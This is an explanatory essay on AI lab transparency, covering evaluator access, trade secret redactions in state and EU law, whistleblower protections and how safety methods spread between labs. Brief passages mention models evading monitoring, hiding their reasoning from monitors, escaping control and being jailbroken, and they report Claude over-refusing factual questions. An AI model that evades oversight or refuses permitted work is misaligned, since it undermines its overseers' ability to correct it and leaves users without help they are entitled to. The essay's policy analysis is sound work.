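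Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that every frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would verify safety commitments, report incidents and examine how the lab trains its models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. As Gyges points out, the evaluators would have less authority than those supervisors, because a bank cannot send its regulator away.

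Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for its competitors. According to EconoTimes, it announced on October 15 that six METR employees had workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. The arrangement lets METR see more, but it gives readers no independent check on what Anthropic removes.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. An auditor needs a clear claim to check and an accepted way to check it, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on private judgments. On this view, publishing the evidence matters even when everyone trusts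 the evaluator, because other researchers need it to develop better methods.

Cotra's argument is convincing for most safety tests and monitoring results, which are of little use to rivals. It is harder to apply to the evidence that Anthropic redacted in November, because publishing it might speed up the race that worries the evaluators. A reasonable compromise for such evidence would be to add a second evaluator and have an independent person rule on redactions. Mowshowitz goes further. He wants Congress to demand the full report, and he endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

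### Loss curves and compute estimates

Labs can also publish a few sensitive numbers themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer idea of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

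For a text of N tokens, pretraining loss is L = −(1/N) × Σ log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. Perplexity is e^L if the logarithm is natural, and lower is better. A perplexity of eight means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) published an analysis of the data for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the results, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model, and found that log-perplexity (L in the formula) had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity went from falling by about 2% a year to about 14%.

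Anyone can repeat that analysis, unlike METR's work at Anthropic. But outsiders cannot check the measurements behind it, because OpenAI tested the models on private text from its own codebase. Loss falling seven times faster also doesn't mean that models are becoming useful seven times faster, because practical ability doesn't improve in proportion to the fall in loss.

Kaplan, who replied with Anthropic's own curve, had doubts about using loss alone to set the common limits that Pachocki had proposed. Loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples:

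| OpenAI models compared | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower (better) for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan also thought that a lab could easily evade the limit by changing its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A lab that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models with unintended aims. Anthropic has thousands of environments for such training, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

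Kaplan proposed tracking three things alongside loss: a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outsiders can estimate overall ability from a released model. To measure how much AI speeds up research, they need much the same kind of internal evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, so Kaplan's plan would be hard to verify without more disclosure or better audits.

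He also wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Anthropic's models had typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. 机器之心 reports that McCandlish made the same point on X, adding that many used far fewer.

For an open model, an outsider can estimate training compute by multiplying active parameters by training tokens by six. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens would need about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Anthropic publishes neither number, so outsiders must infer compute from evidence such as the company's spending and the model's abilities. These inferences are easy to get wrong when methods are improving quickly. If efficiency rises sixfold a year and an analyst assumes threefold, an estimate based on ability will be four times too high after two years.

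Such errors matter for policy because governments often use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. California's frontier AI law, for example, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong user argued that the disclosure was bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If a lab can train a frontier model with less compute than observers expect, someone else who learns its methods may be able to do the same on a smaller, unmonitored cluster. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so its Mythos and Fable models may still have used more than 10^26 operations.

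## Trade secret exemptions in AI transparency laws

Labs can choose whether to release loss curves and compute figures, but some safety disclosures are now mandatory. Since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. New York's similar law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws let developers redact trade secrets, and neither sets up a procedure for checking that they redact only trade secrets.

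How much an AI transparency law reveals depends on what the company must publish, what it may remove, whether officials see the full version, and whether anyone can contest a removal. European Union law gives officials access to a great deal of information, fairly little of which becomes public.

### The rules in California, New York and the European Union

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction,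 committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. When these companies release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

Under SB 53, a company may redact whatever is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret, and it must keep the redacted text for five years. The law does not require it to show that text to anyone.

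California officials receive some information that the public does not. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The redaction clause covers only published documents, but companies can still decide what to leave out of their summaries.

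New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, copies most of these rules from SB 53. Its final text, in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, is slightly stricter because it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while SB 53 requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Developers must also report incidents within 72 hours, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new state office will administer the law and may consider further reporting or publication requirements.

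The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission can also demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Companies must publish a summary of their training data, and under the Commission's template, large companies are asked to list the top 10% of web domains they scraped, by amount of content.

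A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how developers of the most capable models can meet the Act's safety duties. Companies that sign it give the AI Office unredacted copies of their safety frameworks and model reports. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, which are separate from these rules for general-purpose models.

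| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the public gets | Safety framework and risk summaries | The same, with a more detailed framework | Training data summary, and safety summaries where necessary |
| What the company may remove | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details | The same | Sensitive commercial and security details |
| What officials get | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | The same | Unredacted safety documents from signers, and more on request |
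| Procedure for contesting a redaction | None | None | None, but officials can compare the two versions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Whether the American laws cover a particular model can depend on information its developer keeps secret. If the state counts compute as Kaplan did, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below SB 53's threshold, and the company could legally have released them without a risk summary. Outsiders cannot check whether the models fell below the threshold. The California Legislature seems to have anticipated this problem. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, and the Legislature told it to aim for definitions that people outside the company can verify.

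### Hattingh's objections and the final laws

Two weeks before SB 53 became law, Hattingh criticized the trade secret exemptions in draft bills from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. He argued that the public may need to know some genuine trade secrets. For example, a lab might invent a very efficient safety test that any competitor could copy once it knew the basic idea. The lab could lawfully redact the whole procedure, leaving readers unable to judge whether the test was any good.

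He also expected companies to claim too much as trade secrets. The legal definition is so broad that a company that wants to hide something embarrassing can usually find an argument for redacting it.

Both objections apply to the final laws in California and New York, which have neither an exception for information the public needs nor a procedure for challenging redactions. The New York State Legislature also weakened the draft Hattingh criticized by removing a provision that let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division ask for the unredacted document. The new office could try to restore some access through its rules.

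The states still have an indirect way to punish excessive redaction. Both laws allow only "necessary" redactions and let the attorney general fine a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document. They also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. An attorney general could argue that a heavily redacted framework is noncompliant, or that a selective one is misleading. The evidence should still exist because of the five-year retention rule, but the attorney general would have to suspect a violation without having seen the redacted passages.

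Vagueness may be a bigger problem with these laws than redaction. A lab that has to publish only summaries and general descriptions can usually protect a secret by leaving it out. Readers can see where a passage has been blacked out, but they can't tell from a vague summary that something is missing. Stricter limits on redaction could therefore lead companies to write vaguer documents, unless the law also specified how much detail they had to give.

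The harm Hattingh describes is still mostly a prediction. In the best-documented case of a lab hiding evidence important to a safety conclusion, Anthropic redacted METR's assessment under a private agreement.

### When forced disclosure takes property

Hattingh's third objection was that the exemptions could make stricter laws harder to pass later. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides in order to sell them. Congress had changed the confidentiality rules over the years, so the result depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data:

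- Before October 1972, the law made no promise of secrecy, so publishing the data would not be a taking.
- From then until September 1978, the law promised to protect data that a company marked as trade secrets. Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy, so publication could be a taking.
- After that, the law said the agency could disclose the data. Monsanto knew this when it applied, so publication would not be a taking.

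The Court left the law in force because Monsanto could seek compensation from the federal government, although Hattingh says it struck down part of the law. A legislature can therefore sometimes force a company to reveal a secret if the legislature is willing to pay for it. The payment for a valuable AI training method could be enormous.

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court gave companies more protection by invalidating a Massachusetts disclosure rule. The rule required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, which the state planned to publish where this could reduce risks to public health. The state had never promised secrecy, but according to Hattingh, the court found that the companies could reasonably expect it because American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret.

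If California repealed SB 53's trade secret exemption in 2028, a lab could argue that anything it developed in 2027 was like Monsanto's data from the middle period. The argument would be much weaker for a method developed in 2029, unless the court followed *Philip Morris* and found a tradition of secrecy in the AI industry. Hattingh is right that the exemptions strengthen a lab's case, but their effect may not last long. Many training methods become outdated within a year or two, so a stricter law that applied only to new models would soon cover most of the methods that matter.

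New York has left itself more room than California to add rules. Its statute lets the new office consider additional ones, so a lab there can hardly claim that it expected the rules to stay the same. But a regulation probably couldn't cancel the right to redact trade secrets, because that right is in the statute.

### xAI's challenge to California's training data law

An older California law, AB 2013, has no trade secret exemption. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data before making a system available to Californians. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts 12 required topics, including:

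- who owns the datasets or where they came from
- roughly how many data points they contain
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- when it collected them
- whether it used synthetic data.

The first deadline was January 1, 2026, and the law covers systems released since the start of 2022.

xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, sued three days before the deadline. Its complaint called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argued that the law takes its property, violates its freedom of speech and is too vague to follow.

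xAI made the property argument in two forms. It said that California was appropriating its secrets outright, and that even if it wasn't, the law damaged them so badly that the state should have to pay. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knew of no company that had ever won the first kind of claim over a trade secret. For the second, courts weigh three factors from the 1978 case *Penn Central*: the economic harm to the owner, the character of the government's action, including its public purpose, and what the owner could reasonably have expected.

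Hattingh thought xAI would struggle to show much harm. If it had invented a way of filtering data, it could tell the public that it filters its data without explaining how. Such a summary would help readers judge a model's biases, or the risk that someone had planted harmful material in its training data. He also doubted that a company in such a new industry could reasonably have expected regulators to leave it alone. But he conceded that the public's need for this information is less obvious than its need to know what is in food, and that disclosing it only to regulators might meet some of that need.

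In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he found the property claim too abstract, because xAI first had to show that the information qualified as a trade secret. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals".

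xAI could have asked to file the specifics under seal. Its case is also weaker because it has published a summary, as have Anthropic and OpenAI. The one from xAI names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material, which probably gives a rival very little. Its better argument is that the state might later demand more, and that even a partial list of sources could show competitors what data to collect.

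xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on November 18, 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision as of November 28, and AB 2013 remains in force.

The free speech argument could affect many more laws than the property argument. A law that makes a company publish information about its products regulates the company's speech, as LawAI explains, so the outcome depends on how strictly judges review it. xAI wants the strictest test, under which California would need a compelling reason and a closely tailored law. Bernal applied an intermediate test, and California favors a more lenient one for factual information about products. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad victory for xAI on free speech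 could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' new AI law. The trade secret exemptions protect those laws well against property claims but not against free speech claims. Two of xAI's opponents told Transformer that they expected California to win.

### What employees may report

An employee who sees something dangerous may have signed a confidentiality agreement, but the law limits how far an employer can enforce it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives employees immunity from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a lawsuit if they file it under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't cannot collect extra damages or legal fees if it sues the employee.

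The federal immunity covers only suspected violations of law, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. SB 53 reduced this gap partly by making it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework. An employee who learns that the lab skipped a test it had promised to run can now report a suspected violation to California's attorney general, with technical details, and the immunity should apply.

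Second, SB 53 protects some reports about conduct that may be legal. A developer may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or punish the employee for reporting it. The employee can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

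SB 53's whistleblower rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works only on making models more capable probably isn't covered, though California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer's reports of illegal conduct. SB 53's rules also don't cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators.

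New York dropped the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts of the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois included some in its law, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's Trade Secrets Directive is broader than the American immunity. It covers people who reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest, even if they tell someone other than an official.

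A company may try to go further, as OpenAI did in its old exit agreements. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some were worth millions of dollars. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause allowing it. Within days, the company began releasing former employees from the promise.

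That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from reporting to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such reports. Protecting trade secrets did not require OpenAI to ban criticism, since a former employee can call a company reckless without revealing anything confidential. SB 53 would now forbid a contract that stopped a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but not a promise to avoid criticizing the company in public.

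### Auditors in Illinois and under the White House accord

Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement begins on January 1, 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

The developer can redact the auditor's report for the same reasons as in California and New York. It sends the redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, then publishes a redacted copy and a summary (DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor may therefore see more than the state officials who enforce the law. Hattingh doubted that auditors would do much to police redactions, because developers choose their own auditors, who may lack the expertise or interest to settle disputed trade secret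 claims.

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

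Because the commitments are voluntary, each company's contract with its auditor will probably determine what the auditor can see and whom it can tell. An auditor of internal controls might check who can access model weights, whether the company ran its required tests, and who approved a release. The auditor would need records and interviews but few details of how the company trains its models, so trade secrecy should not be a serious obstacle. Judging whether the safety tests are any good would require much deeper access, and the auditor could then face the same redaction problems as METR.

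### The case for exemptions and ways to limit them

The main argument for trade secret exemptions is that anyone can read a public document, including foreign competitors and developers that take fewer precautions. A lab that must give away its discoveries also has less reason to fund the research behind them. This includes safety research, since a company might avoid inventing a better test if it had to hand the test to its rivals, or avoid running one if it had to publish an alarming result. Exemptions also make a law easier to pass and to defend in court. Hattingh agrees that the law has strong reasons to protect AI companies' secrets and objects mainly to making the protection absolute.

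He proposed an exception to the exemption, under which a company could not withhold a trade secret if the public could not be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks, or the company's plans for managing them, without it. The data-ordering trick would stay secret, because readers can understand a model's dangers without it. The lab would have to disclose its efficient safety test if nobody could judge the results without knowing how the test worked.

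Hattingh's rule would be harder to apply to the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report. A company could still redact information to protect public safety, so Anthropic might give that as its reason instead.

For this reason, his second proposal, a procedure for reviewing redactions, may matter more, although Hattingh puts the exception first. The company would send its proposed redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge them. The company could then defend the redactions or suggest another way to inform the public before publishing a revised version. An independent agency could review the redactions instead, which might be wise because few attorneys general employ people who can judge whether a training detail is valuable.

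The United States already does something similar for hazardous chemicals. Under a 1986 federal law, a company that wants to keep a chemical's identity secret must give it to the Environmental Protection Agency and justify the claim. Anyone can petition the agency to review the claim, and a company that makes a frivolous one can be fined. Hattingh also cites state fracking rules and a proposed federal AI liability law. Companies seeking that law's protection would be allowed to redact only secrets unrelated to safety.

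A state could also give redactions an expiry date. After three years, publishing the redacted passages would usually do a lab little harm. The state could extend the period for a foundational method or a detail that would still help an attacker. Publication would let researchers check whether the company's past redactions had been justified, though it would come too late to warn anyone about the model. California and New York already require companies to keep the unredacted text for five years.

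## How safety methods spread between companies

California and New York require large labs to publish their safety frameworks, but neither state requires a lab to explain its safety methods to competitors, so the lab that invents a good method mostly determines whether it reaches other companies.

Suppose five labs each have a 2% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. One lab then finds a method that halves its risk. If it keeps the method to itself, the overall chance falls only to 1 − (0.98^4 × 0.99), or 8.7%. If all five labs adopt it, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. A lab that keeps the method secret therefore prevents about four-fifths of the possible reduction.

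Independence means that a failure at one lab makes a failure at another no more or less likely. That is doubtful, because labs train similar models on similar data and may share the same flaws. At the opposite extreme, a year that is bad enough to cause a failure at a well-protected lab also causes one at every other lab:

| | Independent failures | Failures that coincide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No lab has the method | 9.6% | 2% |
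| One lab has it | 8.7% | 2% |
| All five labs have it | 4.9% | 1% |

Sharing helps in both columns, but a method that stays at one lab has no effect in the second. The percentages are illustrative, and the example assumes that the method works equally well at every lab and that no lab responds by taking more risks.

### How a method gets out

| Channel | What another company gets | What it may still lack |
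| --- | --- | --- |
| Paper | The idea, and evidence that it worked | The data, the settings and the failed attempts |
| Released code, tests or weights | Something its engineers can run | Permission for some uses |
| Joint study | Another lab's findings about its models | The training methods behind the other lab's models |
| Industry body | Confidential warnings and advice | Whatever the other members hold back |
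| Staff move | Know-how that no paper contains | The right to use the former employer's secrets |

Safety methods often spread through publications and through people changing companies at the same time. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the lab trains the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published an early version for video games and simulated robots in 2017. Two of the six authors, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, later co-founded Anthropic, which published its own work on RLHF in 2022. Another, Jan Leike, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. Anthropic could have learned the basic method from the paper alone, but it also had people who knew what the paper had left out.

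### Constitutional AI and Llama Guard

Anthropic published Constitutional AI in December 2022. The method reduces the number of human judgments needed to train a model to avoid harmful answers. The lab writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and trains the model in two stages:

1. The model answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. The lab trains the model on the rewritten answers.
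2. The model writes pairs of answers, and an AI model picks the one that fits a principle better. The lab uses these choices in place of human ones for a further stage that otherwise resembles RLHF.

A year later, Google's report on its first Gemini models described a technique loosely inspired by Constitutional AI, with Google's content policies as the constitution. Google said its safety methods together prevented most of the harmful text it had identified, but did not isolate this technique's contribution. Hugging Face published code for applying the method to open models in February 2024. DeepSeek said in December 2024 that it had used the method to train its V3 model.

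In December 2023, Meta published a paper on Llama Guard and released the model's weights for download. Llama Guard is a language model that reads a user's request or a chatbot's answer and labels it safe or unsafe, using categories such as violence and self-harm. By April 2024, NVIDIA researchers had built their own safety filters by training Llama Guard further on conversations they had labeled.

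NVIDIA took four months and Google took twelve, which fits the idea that finished tools spread faster than written methods. But two cases are too few to establish that, and Google may have started using Constitutional AI long before it said so. Both examples are also successes, and other cases are harder to find, because a company that quietly copies a rival's method leaves no public record and few people write about a published method that nobody adopted.

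### The 2025 joint statement and cross-evaluation

In July 2025 about 40 researchers, including staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They warned that developers could lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning for bad intentions by training the reasoning to look good or by building models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. They asked developers to measure how well this monitoring works, publish the results, and consider them when training and releasing models.

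The statement quickly spread a warning among companies that compete hard, but it did not commit any of them to act on it. A lab that ignored the advice might gain a cheaper or more capable model, and outsiders would struggle to notice that it had done so because training methods are secret. OpenAI did publish tests for monitorability that December.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards for the tests, and they published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse, such as making drugs or biological weapons. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's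 own reasoning models refused less often but made up more answers.

When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, each learned about weaknesses that its own tests might have missed, and neither had to reveal how it trained its models. Anthropic used automated agents for its tests, and in October it released Petri, an open-source tool that works the same way, so other developers could run tests like these.

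Competition still limited the arrangement. Wired reported on August 1 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking terms that forbid using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests.

### What staff say about unpublished research

Labs also do safety research that they never publish. The 2025 forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes staff who give different impressions of how much. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that most of OpenAI's safety work "isn't published" and that the company should release more. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that most of its research relevant to existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) is published.

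Both could be right. French-Owen was describing a large effort focused on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons, while Gao was talking about a narrower field.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said he had met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to existential risk. Gao had not felt such pressure but thought he might be unusually good at ignoring it. A former policy researcher said that publishing required a growing number of approvals, and that it was much harder to publish about a problem without a solution. But a former member of OpenAI's technical staff said the Superalignment team, disbanded in 2024, had mostly been free to publish. A prominent Anthropic staff member said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish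 everything.

This is weak evidence about how much research the labs withhold. The post relies on a handful of people, several of them anonymous, found online or through personal contacts. Each saw only part of a company. Former employees may have grievances, and current ones have reasons to speak well of their employer. A few credible witnesses can show that some safety research stays internal, but not what share of it does, or whether any of it would have made another lab safer.

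The post suggests comparing how many safety papers and other papers each lab publishes over time. That would help, but a lab might publish fewer safety papers because it was doing less safety research, not because it was hiding more. An auditor could get a better answer by taking a list of the lab's finished projects and checking how many had been published after a year and why the lab had held back the others.

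The post also suggests commercial motives for what it calls safety hoarding. A lab might want a reputation as the only safe company, or a head start when governments tighten their rules. One commenter objected that a customer has little reason to pay for a lower risk of catastrophe, because everyone shares that risk whichever lab the customer chooses. If so, labs have more reason to hoard methods that make their products reliable than methods that only prevent disasters, though many methods do both.

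### Crash data at self-driving car companies

Better evidence comes from the self-driving car industry. In *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues studied why companies rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes. In 2023 they interviewed 12 people at 12 organizations for 50 to 90 minutes each. Half worked in the traditional car industry and half for specialists in self-driving technology. Two researchers labeled the ideas in the transcripts and grouped them into themes.

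The interviewees all saw benefits in sharing data. One complained that companies' test cars kept collecting the same data on the same streets around San Francisco. The interviewees thought that privacy and storage problems were solvable, and that privacy could even serve as an excuse. The main obstacle was that the data would reveal how a company defined danger, how it had built its machine learning systems and where its cars failed. The data might also expose the company or its drivers to legal liability. Companies had also spent heavily on preparing the data, and one had a team of 600 to 700 people labeling it.

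The sample was small and Western, and the researchers recruited through their own professional networks. They acknowledge that people who agree to discuss proprietary work may be unusually open, so the study could understate the industry's secrecy. They also relied on interviews and did not observe how the interviewees' companies handled requests for data.

Like crash records, AI labs' records of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and of misbehaving agents can reveal weaknesses and how the lab's systems work. METR's report on Anthropic had a similar problem, because the evidence about risk was also evidence about the company's best research.

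The comparison with self-driving car companies is weaker for safety methods than for incident data. A car company that shares crash data gives away the thing it paid to collect, but Anthropic could explain Constitutional AI without releasing its training data. Car companies also compete directly on safety, because a self-driving car that crashes often is a bad product, while an AI lab can sell a very capable model even if it poses a small risk of catastrophe. Finally, the large AI labs already publish many safety papers voluntarily, while car companies share little crash data beyond what the law requires. The study therefore makes it quite plausible that AI labs hoard incident data, but it is only weak evidence that they hoard methods.

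### Good reasons to withhold a method

Some safety methods also make models more capable, and RLHF is the standard example. In a 2022 OpenAI study, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, which also relied on RLHF, came out that November and set off a commercial race. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 paper, argued in 2023 that avoiding RLHF would have left people underestimating AI for longer, with more abrupt progress later. Constitutional AI is a less famous example. DeepSeek used it for V3 and credited it with raising the model's scores in subjective evaluations.

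As a rough test, sharing such a method in the five-lab example makes the other four labs safer unless the extra capability more than doubles their underlying risk. If it raised that risk from 2% to 5%, the method would halve it to 2.5%, and the chance of at least one failure would be 10.5%, higher than if nobody had invented the method. Few single methods are likely to raise risk that much, but a lab can't measure the increase in advance, and it would be reasonable to hold back a method that mainly improved capability.

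A lab may also withhold details that would help an attacker. Computer security researchers have debated this practice for decades, and *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) applies lessons from their field to AI. The paper accepts that hiding a system's design can make it harder to attack, but argues that relying on secrecy creates a false sense of security, because the flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the developer privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes.

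This works less well for AI because a model trained to resist one jailbreak may still be vulnerable to a slightly different one, and nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded. Still, a lab can usually describe a type of attack and the defense against it without sharing the exact prompts.

The time needed to write up a safety method is a weaker reason for withholding it, since a lab can publish a brief technical note. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a lab might also hide a safeguard that is expensive to run, to avoid criticism for not using it. Anthropic, by contrast, published its method for Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025. These are filters trained on examples generated from a written set of rules, and Anthropic disclosed that they added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

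### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

Labs can share sensitive findings with each other without publishing them. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded nonprofit, founded in 2023, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All its member companies signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes what it covers:

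- flaws in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break into or manipulate a model
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

A company that receives this information may use it only for safety and security. For example, it could improve its filters or tests, or generate training data to correct a known weakness.

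The agreement covers problems much more clearly than solutions. A member could warn the others that its model had learned to evade monitoring without explaining how it had fixed this. Members seem to share some defenses, since the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions "enhanced safety protocols" alongside collections of jailbreaks. The Forum also says sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it has not described those improvements in enough detail for outsiders to judge them. The agreement is not public, so it is unclear what happens to a member that takes information and offers nothing in return.

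SpaceXAI, the Chinese labs and smaller startups are not members, although the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies. Partial membership still helps. If four of the five labs in the example adopted the method, the chance of at least one failure would be 5.9%, close to the 4.9% if all five adopted it. The benefit would be smaller if the lab left out was the most reckless.

### Antitrust law and safety cooperation

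The Forum has to be careful because its members compete with each other. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition.

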